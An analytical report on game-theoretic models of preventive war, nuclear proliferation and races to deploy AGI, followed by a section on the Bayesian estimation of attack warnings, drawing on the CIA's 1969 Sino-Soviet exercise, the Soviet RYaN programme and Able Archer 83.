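The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 40 per cent in five yearly steps of four points, the first step gives 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.096, which is below the 0.11 threshold for war. The later steps give even less, so there is no war. When each step is small, the rising state can keep the peace with yearly concessions. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over things that confer power, such as strategic territory.

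The condition also suggests when the attack will come. If the fall to 40 per cent is two years away, waiting one year is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, more than the 5 from attacking now, so the declining state waits until the last year before the fall. An estimator can list the events that will weaken her rival's position and test each one against the condition. New air defences that cut the rival's chance of winning from 60 to 57 per cent would not justify a war. Moving a plant underground would easily justify one if it cut the chance from 57 to 35 per cent, and the danger would be greatest in the months before the move.

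Patient governments are more willing to attack in this model. With δ at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75, so a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning would never attack, however steep its decline. In the ten-year example of a strike on a bomb programme, it was leaders with short horizons who found a strike worthwhile. The results differ because that strike only delayed the programme, whereas Fearon's war settles the dispute permanently. An estimator should therefore find out whether a rival is planning a raid or a decisive war before deciding what its leaders' patience implies.

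The cost of war, c, has little effect on the decision to attack until it is very large. Raising c from 1 to 4 lowers the value of attacking from 5 to 2, but it also lowers the value of waiting from 3.7 to 1, because a state that would suffer more from war can be forced to accept worse terms next year. Beyond 4, the rising state will take everything anyway, so further increases lower only the value of attacking. When c reaches 5, half the value of the entire future, the declining state prefers to wait. This helps explain why second-strike capability protects a rising state better than moderately strong conventional forces.

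A rising state can sometimes avoid the attack by growing less. If the rising state in the example accepted limits that kept the declining state's chance of winning at 55 per cent, it would get 5 units in total, compared with 3 from a war. Fearon thinks the European powers' former practice of "compensating" one another after territorial gains can be understood in this way. The limits must be hard to reverse, because otherwise the declining state would again have a reason to attack.

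Fearon applies similar reasoning to the advantage of striking first. To keep the peace, a deal has to give each side at least what it would expect from attacking, and these two shares may add up to more than the whole. Suppose one side would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked, its rival would win 60 per cent of the time if it attacked instead, and war would cost each a tenth of the stake. The first side then needs at least 60 per cent of the stake and its rival at least 50, so no split can satisfy both. But Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars, since the governments of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides would prefer to attacking.

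### When the rival's progress is uncertain

Now suppose the declining state does not know exactly when its position will worsen. Each year there is a chance, h, that the rising state finishes a weapon that cuts the declining state's chance of winning from 60 to 40 per cent. If the weapon is not finished, the declining state faces the same choice a year later. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (3h + 5(1 − h)), which is less than the 5 it expects from attacking now if h is above 27.8 per cent. A state that thinks the weapon is probably several years away should wait, even if it is certain that the weapon will come.

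This may help to explain why the United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that included the words "drop one on Stalin". Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, argue that he held back partly because Americans expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did. Other accounts emphasise moral objections or a lack of readiness for war. All three could have contributed, but expectations about when a rival will get the bomb are the easiest for an estimator to track, because intelligence agencies record them.

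Their model also differs from Fearon's in that a new weapon may arrive on either side, so a state may expect a war later and fight now to avoid fighting it in worse conditions. War can also begin before either side has the weapon, if one is much more likely to get it. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had just acquired muskets attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe interpret these wars as partly preventive. The side with the advantage may therefore be the one that strikes, to keep its advantage.

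Bas and Coe later studied a state that can see only part of a rival's nuclear programme. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the programme has two stages, and the watching state sometimes learns which one it has reached. They show that if the final stage is worth going to war over, the state attacks as soon as it learns that the programme has reached that stage. Without news, it grows steadily more worried, and after enough periods it may attack anyway.

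Suppose a programme has a 40 per cent chance each year of reaching the final stage and, from the year it gets there, a 50 per cent chance each year of producing a bomb. The table uses Bas and Coe's formula to show what the watcher should believe if it knew that the programme was in the first stage and has since learned only that there is still no bomb.

| Years without news | Chance the programme is in its final stage | Chance of a bomb in the coming year |
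|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 38% | 31% |
| 3 | 46% | 34% |
| Watcher learns it is in the final stage | 100% | 50% |

A watcher whose threshold for attacking is 27.8 per cent would wait through the first silent year and attack after the second. If it put the chance of reaching the final stage slightly higher, it would attack a year earlier. The date of a strike can therefore be much harder to predict than the rival's reasoning.

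In this model, the watcher worries more as time passes because the programme is more likely to have left its first stage. The silence itself is not evidence of progress, since news is equally likely to arrive in either stage. The watcher starts counting again from zero after a reliable report that the programme is still in its first stage. A government with an idle programme may know that nothing has happened since the last inspection, but its rival does not. To estimate the risk of a strike, the government should therefore count the years since its rival last had good information, not the years since its own engineers last made progress. By that measure, Iran's tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, which no inspector has entered, become more dangerous to Iran each year even if they are empty.

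The watching state may also attack a programme that never got beyond the first stage, or hold off on one that then finishes early. Bas and Coe compared the model with past cases and found that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explained most of what happened between governments seeking the bomb and their potential attackers. This is encouraging for the model, but scholars often know the intelligence estimates in more detail for cases that became crises.

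Bas and Coe argue in another paper that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely either very early or late, when the programme seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, but they are backed by the threat of immediate war, while early deals rely on sanctions. So reports that a programme is nearly finished should raise an estimator's probabilities of both a strike and an agreement. If she raises only the probability of a strike, she will probably overestimate it.

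### When the programme itself may not exist

Washington knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but not how far it had got. Sometimes outsiders aren't sure that a programme even exists. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, not from economic growth. If rivals could see such investments perfectly, the threat of a preventive war would deter the investments and there would be peace. A government that may be able to build in secret is tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

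In their model, arming in secret is not worth trying if the gain from the weapon, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is less than the cost of the programme. If a weapon would bring its owner 2 units and cost 0.4, a detection rate of 80 per cent is just enough to deter a secret programme, because the expected gain then equals the cost. At 60 per cent the expected gain is 0.8, twice the cost, so arming in secret is worth trying.

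Better monitoring should therefore bring peace, but Bas and Coe warn that it can also encourage proliferation. The two results concern different kinds of information. A state will find it harder to start a programme unnoticed if its rival can better detect whether one exists. Once the rival knows about the programme, better information about its progress may let the rival wait with more confidence, which probably makes the early stages safer for the state that is building. An estimator should ask which kind of information her rival has just gained before deciding whether it makes a strike more likely.

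In models like this, when detection is poor, a government that never armed would give its rival no reason to attack, but if the rival never attacked, the government could arm safely. Each side may therefore act unpredictably, so even someone who knew both sides' interests perfectly could estimate only the probability of an attack.

### The race to be first

Governments that fear a closing window can also speed up their own programmes. Economists have studied this kind of race between firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. The technology gets cheaper over time, but a firm that waits too long loses customers to its rival.

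In this invented example, two firms can each buy a new machine, and the market for its product ends in year 15. A firm earns 10 a year while it alone has the machine, 4 a year once both have it, and nothing without it. The machine's price falls quickly at first and then slowly. The firm that buys second does best to wait until year 5, because until then the price falls by more than the 4 a year it would earn with the machine. It then pays 19 and earns 4 a year for 10 years, for a total profit of 10 × 4 − 19 = 21.

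| Year the first firm buys | Price of the machine | First firm's total profit | Second firm's total profit | First firm's profit if a year alone earns only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 15 | 21 | −10 |
| 1 | 59 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 46 | 24 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 (both buy) | 19 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

If both firms had to fix their dates in advance, one would buy in year 3 and make 26, and the other would make 21. Reinganum used that assumption in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms react to each other instead. The firm that expects 21 could make 24 by buying in year 2. Its rival sees this and considers year 1. The first purchase moves earlier until being first is worth no more than being second, which happens in year 1. The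 first firm then pays 59 for a machine that would have cost 34 two years later, and loses the extra profit of 5 from waiting.

In the last column, a year alone earns only 5, so neither firm gains by moving early and both buy in year 5. This matches Fudenberg and Tirole's finding that late adoption by both can be stable if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. Rivals therefore race to finish first only if the winner's prize is large.

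An estimator forecasting when a rival's programme will finish can take into account how much the rival's government values being first. The engineers' ideal schedule corresponds to year 3, but a government that puts a high value on being first may finish nearer year 1 by spending more or using untested parts. Anyone planning to strike before the programme finishes would then have less time than the ideal schedule suggests.

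Other versions of the game give different results. With more than two firms, first and later adopters need not earn equal profits, and *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that intuitions from the two-player game can fail. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) shows that a tiny head start can sometimes be enough to make rivals give up, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) extends the theory to rivals who hide their progress. The simple result is therefore easiest to trust in a race between two governments that can watch each other.

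### Does a worse catastrophe stop the race?

The machine in the example could lose its buyer money but harm no one else. The finance scholar David Tan models a race in which the winner's failure would ruin both sides, using the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that a larger catastrophe makes a nuclear first strike less attractive but does not delay the deployment of AGI.

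Suppose deploying AGI costs 1 unit and works safely 80 per cent of the time. The first side to deploy it safely wins a prize V, and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both sides lose 10. Deploying first is worth 0.8V − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 0.8V − 3. Coming second is worth −2, because the second side shares the risk but has no chance of the prize. Deploying first is therefore better if V is above 1.25. If failure loses each side 100 instead of 10, the values become 0.8V − 21 and −20, but the threshold is still 1.25 because the expected loss from failure is the same for both sides and cancels.

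AGI would need a V of 3.75 in the first case and 26.25 in the second to be worth deploying on its own merits. Tan calls the range between the two lines the "suicide region", because each government deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. One of his propositions reverses a subtraction, but this doesn't affect the result. For the nuclear comparison, he assumes that a government that doesn't strike survives and loses nothing. The damage from retaliation then counts only against striking, so a more destructive war raises the prize needed to justify a strike.

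The contrast depends mostly on what each government expects the other to do. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway in the AGI case and will not attack in the nuclear case. Suppose instead that a government thinks that, if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability r. If V is 3 and the loss from a catastrophe is 10, deploying is worth −0.6 and waiting is worth −2r, so deploying is better only if r is above 30 per cent. If the loss is 100, deploying is worth −18.6 and waiting −20r, and the threshold rises to 93 per cent. A worse catastrophe does deter a government, unless it is nearly certain that its rival will deploy.

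This is Ellsberg's strike threshold, the loss from going first divided by the loss from going second. A shared catastrophe adds the same amount to both losses and pushes the ratio towards 1, as Ellsberg wanted. More destructive nuclear weapons on both sides might multiply both losses by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. If both cases allow for the same doubt about the rival, the shared catastrophe may therefore be a better deterrent than more destructive weapons. Tan would reply that the AGI race is already under way, so r is close to 1. He may be right, but that is a claim about what two governments believe, and the algebra does not establish it.

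Three other assumptions also matter:

1. Both sides are equally likely to fail. Tan relaxes this one himself. If a government believes that it has an 80 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival only 75 per cent, the prize that justifies going first falls from 1.25 to about 0.6, and a worse catastrophe lowers it further. By the same formula, a government that admits to being the less careful one needs a larger prize as the catastrophe grows. Governments probably admit this rarely.
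2. The second side gets almost nothing. If it received a quarter of the prize, the dividing line would rise from 1.25 to 2.5. At 40 per cent it would reach 6.25, which is where a planner who counted both sides' losses would put it, and with equal shares there would be no reason to go first.
3. Waiting has no value of its own. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the price of the option to wait for later research. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game that option is what the race destroys, so his model cannot say how much earlier deployment comes.

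Tan also argues that if each side could reliably verify the other's progress, the race would be calmer while both were far from finishing. Close to the end, though, verification could set off a sprint, because a government that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Similarly, in Bas and Coe's model, a state watching a rival's nuclear programme attacks as soon as it learns that the programme has reached its final stage.

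### RAND's models of the AGI race

Researchers at RAND have built several simpler games about the same race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than a half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

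Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, that gain is 16. If c is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. If c is above 16, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Tan's result applies only when the rival has already chosen to race.

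Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Countries then care about the ordinary profits that AI brings along the way. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn a country only about 0.7 more per round than breaking away would for the country to keep to it. If that chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. By this reasoning, restraint should be hardest to keep when both sides think that AGI is close. However, because the chance of arrival is fixed, the model does not cover a race in which AGI visibly gets closer.

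Several results would change if two racers were more dangerous than one, which the paper lists as a possible extension. Suppose one accelerating country creates a cost of 10 and two create a cost of 30. Joining the race would then add 20 to a country's losses for a gain of 16, so it should hold back even if its rival does not. The game also assumes that both governments have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks. A government that believes in the prize and doubts the danger would accelerate even when c is in fact high.

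In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states racing for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. They assume that pausing carries no risk of catastrophe and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, a figure they take from surveys of researchers. If losing control would be bad enough, each state does better to pause, even without a promise from the other. If it would be less bad and the two are almost level, both race. In one of the cases in between, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. They expect perceptions of the risk to grow, but Tan expects even a serious accident to change little, because second place would still be worth almost nothing.

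Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. In his first, single-round game, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulating risk of misuse, loss of control or proliferation. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help if careful development has high enough payoffs in the meantime. Whether a long race is safer than a short one therefore depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses.

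The proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) also relies on the threat of sabotage. A government that expects to lose a race might go further and start a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, but in this report's terms it would be preventive.

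Whether that claim holds depends on the cost of war and how soon the race might be lost, as Fearon's numbers show. If losing the race would cut a state's chance of winning a war from 60 per cent to zero, and a war would cost one year's stake, the state would attack once its chance of losing the race in the coming year passed 11 per cent. If its chance of winning a war would fall only to 40 per cent, the threshold would be 28 per cent. In the first case, a war costing four years' stake would raise the threshold to 44 per cent, and at five or more even certain loss of the race would not justify an attack. An estimator who hears a government call second place intolerable should therefore still ask what it thinks a war would cost, and whether it expects the leader to finish this year or in ten.

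## Updating the estimate as warning signs arrive

The watcher in Bas and Coe's model uses Bayes' theorem, a 1763 result in probability theory, to revise its estimate of a rival's progress each year. The theorem applies to any kind of news, so an estimator who fears an attack can use it to decide how much a troop movement, a speech or a quiet week should change her mind. In September 1969 the CIA tried using it to judge whether the Soviet Union was about to attack China.

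### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that China wanted to deter Soviet aggression, but that Moscow took the ambush as proof of hostility. The Soviet Union then combined offers of talks with threats. In June its bombers moved to Mongolia and Siberia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August its troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers near the border with Soviet Kazakhstan. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Late that month American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean that crews are preparing aircraft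 for an attack.

American officials disagreed about these signs. The State Department doubted that Davydov knew his leaders' plans. Its embassy in Moscow said it would expect more effort to prepare the Soviet public for war before a real attack. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that the chance of a strike was "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought that the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly. Rogers's phrase could mean 40 per cent or 5, so nobody could tell how far apart the two men were, or how much the next week's news should change either man's estimate.

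### How the CIA's exercise worked

On 30 August the CIA asked six senior analysts, each from a different office, how likely a Soviet attack was in September. They answered 0.20, 0.85, 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. Each then produced two series of weekly estimates, which Charles Fisk describes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972). For the first, they read the latest intelligence and stated a new probability directly. For the second, they listed the past week's events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then judged how likely each event was to have really happened, how likely it would be if an attack was coming, and how likely it would be if none was. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a new probability, which became the starting point for the following week.

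The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the rule, which he had helped the CIA to test:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an indicator if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if none is. Fisk's examples include the Soviet army calling up no reservists that week. Suppose Analyst D, who began with a 25 per cent estimate, thought there was a 45 per cent chance of seeing no call-up if an attack was coming and a 90 per cent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so D's odds of an attack fall from 1:3 to 1:6, or a probability of 14 per cent.

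Suppose D then learns that Siberian factories are running full shifts, and gives this a ratio of 0.5 as well. Finally, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visits Beijing, and D gives the visit a ratio of 0.8. The odds are now 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1/15, or a probability of about 6 per cent.

But the factories may have had full shifts only because nobody had called up their workers. In that case D should count the first two signs as one piece of evidence. The odds are then 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/15, or a probability of about 12 per cent, so the double counting roughly halved the estimate. The organisers of the exercise watched for this. When one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe about American reactions to a war, and another listed a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials, the organisers put a single entry on the merged list. Fisk concedes that separating the events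 was sometimes difficult.

Double counting can also happen when the starting figure already reflects some of the warning signs. By 30 August the analysts could have known about Davydov's question and the grounded aircraft. If those signs had already raised D's estimate to 0.25, D could not use them again in the first week of September without counting them twice. Starting from the base rate of past cases avoids this problem, as long as the estimator has not already raised that rate because of the same news.

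Analysts who agree on how to weigh every event may still reach very different estimates. The analyst who began at 0.85 had odds about 23 times as high as the analysts who began at 0.20. If a month of news had a combined likelihood ratio of 0.2 for all of them, the first would finish at 0.53 and the others at 0.05. The difference would come entirely from their estimates on 30 August.

The estimate also depends on the time left for an attack, which shrank every day because the question covered only the period to 29 September. If D thought an attack equally likely on any day, the initial 25 per cent would have fallen to about 8 per cent by 20 September, even if D had learned nothing from the intelligence about Soviet plans. A direct estimate that stayed level through the month would have been too high for this reason alone.

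### Five lower tracks and no attack

No attack came. The Bayesian estimates had stayed below the direct ones all month for five of the six analysts, so an official who relied on them would have worried less and been right. The exception was Analyst B, who had begun at 0.85.

This is weak evidence that the method is better. An analyst who had written "zero" every week would have beaten both methods. The six pairs of tracks were also not six separate tests, because they all covered the same month and the same peaceful outcome.

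Bayes' theorem can also measure how little evidence a quiet month provides. Suppose one method gives a 10 per cent chance of attack in a given month and another gives 20 per cent. A quiet month has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.125. An attack would favour the second by 2 to 1, so it would take about six quiet months to offset the evidence from one attack. Zlotnick saw the same difficulty in testing Bayes' theorem on current events. Most weeks bring little change, but a warning system is meant to catch the rare exceptions.

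Laboratory experiments give better evidence that people change their minds too slowly. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967) describes experiments at the University of Michigan with two boxes of poker chips, one 60 per cent red and the other 40 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, a person who draws 12 red and 8 blue chips from one of the boxes should give odds of 5 to 1 that it is the mostly red one. The students shifted their odds less than that. In a version with invented intelligence reports, their own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but they typically said 2 to 1. When the ratios implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they said about 6 to 1.

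If the CIA's analysts were similarly slow, that would explain why most of their Bayesian tracks ran lower in a month when the news pointed towards peace. If so, the tracks should also rise faster before a real attack, though this could not be tested in 1969. But each draw of a poker chip is separate evidence, whereas intelligence reports often overlap. A person who moves slowly may be making a rough allowance for that overlap. D should have made the same allowance by stopping at 12 per cent.

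Fisk was cautious about the forecasts but more confident about the records. Before the exercise, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. Afterwards, the records showed that Analyst B had treated Kosygin's visit as irrelevant while Analyst E had treated it as strong evidence against war, so the two could argue about the visit itself. Other participants wrote that the meetings exposed them to facts and arguments from other offices that they might otherwise have missed.

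The records were less clear about what the analysts were forecasting. Fisk's report describes the event as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities and later as a major attack. The table of starting estimates calls it a nuclear attack, and the account of the weekly questions calls it a Sino-Soviet war. A raid on one plant with ordinary bombs would be an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities but not a nuclear attack. A large border war might count as a major attack and a Sino-Soviet war without being an attempt to destroy those capabilities. If the analysts heard different descriptions, some of the gap between 0.20 and 0.85 may have come from the wording.

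### The method after 1969

The CIA also tried the method on past crises, where it could check the estimates against an event that did happen. Zlotnick's 1967 paper reports a test using the evidence available in 1962 about Soviet missiles in Cuba. The odds start in January at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles, fall to 3 to 1 against by mid-September, and are even by the end of the first week of October, about nine days before President Kennedy learned of the missiles. The change is more impressive than the even odds, and it was large enough to justify a closer look at the island. However, the analysts who chose the likelihood ratios in 1967 knew the outcome, which may have influenced their choices even if they tried to ignore it.

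That replay also produced two rules. The first was to treat several reports of one event as a single item of evidence. Up to 1962 the United States had received more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs could not confirm any of them. A likelihood ratio of only 1.05 for each of 200 reports would multiply the odds by more than 17,000. The second rule was to discount unreliable sources. If a source had an even chance of being right, the analysts used the square root of the likelihood ratio, which turned a ratio of 1.5 into about 1.2. They had to judge the source by its past record. An analyst who distrusts refugees' reports of missiles because he doubts there are any missiles is using his conclusion as evidence.

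From 1974 the agency published regular Bayesian reports on three possible wars: a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet conflict and an Arab-Israeli one. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* works through an example in which an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 per cent likely if an attack is planned and 80 per cent likely if it is not, so the estimate rises to 12 per cent. The rise is small because a finance minister might say this in any difficult year.

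The reports dealt with several problems that an estimator working alone will also meet:

1. Old evidence goes stale. The reports always looked 30 days ahead, so the analysts periodically dropped old items and recalculated.
2. Newspapers and spies report events, and rarely report that nothing happened. When necessary, the analysts therefore also rated how likely it was that they would have seen only these events if an attack was coming.
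3. A probability of zero is permanent, because no later evidence can raise it. The analysts used a very small number instead.
4. Some analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted. This became much rarer once the charts stopped showing whose line was whose.

The reports took at least three days to reach their readers, too slow for a crisis. They correctly indicated that no war was coming in the periods they covered, but Schweitzer accepted that their predictive value would remain uncertain until a war broke out during one of the exercises.

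### When a bluff looks like an attack

The no-attack hypothesis often covers both a calm rival and one that wants to frighten its neighbour into giving way. Zlotnick warned that troop movements near the peak of a crisis may give an analyst almost no information, because a state only applying pressure will move troops too. In 1969 the Soviet Union had good reason to apply pressure, since it wanted China to negotiate about the border.

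Suppose an analyst in August 1969 gives a 10 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is preparing an attack, 30 per cent that it is bluffing and 60 per cent that it is doing neither. The Soviet air force then stops flying, which she thinks 80 per cent likely before an attack, 40 per cent likely in a bluff and 2 per cent likely otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.012. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 38, 57 and 6 per cent. Davydov then asks his question, which she thinks 50 per cent likely in either an attack or a bluff and 1 per cent likely otherwise. The first sign nearly quadrupled the chance of an attack, but the second, which sounds more alarming, raises it only to 40 per cent. She had already almost ruled out the possibility that the Soviet Union was doing neither, and she thought the question equally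 likely in the other two cases.

The analyst should look for signs that a bluffer would not bother to produce. A bluffer wants its preparations to be seen, while an attacker usually wants to hide them, so a costly preparation that the rival tried to conceal suggests a planned attack rather than a bluff.

A different problem arises when news changes the rival's plans instead of revealing them. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped the warning would stop them, so an analyst who raised the estimate just because he was more likely to give such a warning if missiles were coming would ignore its possible effect on Soviet plans. In such cases, Zlotnick suggests asking what the odds would be now if they had been even before the news. Those odds are the likelihood ratio to use. An estimator should treat her own government's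 alerts and speeches in the same way.

### A list of 292 signs

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert and began a programme called RYaN (a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack") to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, according to Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study published by the CIA. By 1984 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had compiled a catalogue of 292 indicators, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer.

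The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes obvious signs, such as an order to launch missiles or the president's departure for a nuclear shelter. It also includes a large number of official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving dinners or returning from holiday early, campaigns for blood donors, the closing of large museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. Some entries mention more activity "than usual", but almost none gives the usual level. A rare exception is the entry on NATO's intelligence overviews, which puts the usual rate at one every 24 hours. Without such a figure for parked cars, a reader can't work out a likelihood ratio.

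Invented figures show why this matters.

| Sign | Chance if an attack is coming | Chance in an ordinary month | Odds change if seen | Odds change if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late work at the Pentagon | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | × 0.13 |
| National blood drive | 30% | 20% | × 1.5 | × 0.88 |
| President moves to a shelter | 40% | 0.1% | × 400 | × 0.60 |

Late work is almost unavoidable before an attack, so a dark Pentagon is reassuring, but lit windows are only weak evidence that an attack is coming. A move to a shelter is strong evidence of a coming attack, but its absence is little reassurance. An estimator needs both kinds of sign and has to record when they are absent as well as when they are seen.

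Soviet officials saw part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in August 1984 between the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service. The KGB's Major General Shapkin worried that a large number of indicators could mislead them and wanted to keep only those that were indispensable to a surprise attack. This would have made it easier to rule out an attack, because the absence of an indispensable sign is strong evidence against one. It would not have made an attack easier to detect, because some indispensable signs, such as late work at the Pentagon, also appear when no attack is planned.

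A long list of warning signs can mislead anyone who counts only the signs that appear. Suppose each of the 292 has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month and a 10 per cent chance if an attack is coming, and that the signs are independent. Each sign that appears doubles the odds of an attack. About 15 will appear in an ordinary month, and 15 doublings multiply the odds by more than 30,000. But each of the 277 missing signs lowers the odds by about 5 per cent. Together the 292 results cut the odds to about a hundredth of what they were, so 15 sightings are strong evidence that no attack is coming. In reality the signs are far from independent, because a single crisis in Lebanon could fill the White House car park, cancel holidays and bring ambassadors home. Neither figure is therefore realistic, but a count of 15 still can't be interpreted without knowing how many signs appear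 in an ordinary month.

Moscow also had a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that, by the model's calculations, Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power by 1984. That figure could help explain why the United States might want to strike, but it could not show whether an attack was under way.

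### November 1983

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 version had some new features. According to Jones and colleagues, commanders moved to alternate war headquarters and tried new release procedures, the scenario took forces through every stage of alert on paper, and some aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Able Archer concluded a larger exercise that had included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

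The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than it had to earlier exercises. It flew more than 36 intelligence flights, grounded its other aircraft from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter. Fighter-bomber units in East Germany had orders to keep a squadron in each regiment armed and ready at 30 minutes' notice. According to papers published by the National Security Archive (2018), an American research group that collects declassified documents, Moscow told KGB offices in western Europe on 8 or 9 November to report on the alert status of American bases. The London office took this as a sign of RYaN concerns.

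The American warning system missed most of this at the time. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, later explained how the grounding of Soviet aircraft went unnoticed, in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. The grounding began after dark on a Wednesday. Two days without flying were followed by a weekend, and the Monday was 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Each quiet day had an innocent explanation, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The Americans raised a warning only around 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday, which would have made an unusual halt in Soviet flying informative again.

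Perroots had seen one report of the Soviet alert on 5 November. He advised his commander to watch the situation and not to raise the readiness of real forces. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed American intelligence for the White House, called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots was unsure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned later.

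How close this came to war is still disputed. The board concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet leaders never considered striking first and that RYaN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project". He quotes Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, telling the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The record of the 1984 talks in Berlin gives Miles some support, since the KGB had set up its special RYaN division only that July. But Moscow could become alarmed without a finished system, and in November 1983 it was already asking its agents for signs of an attack.

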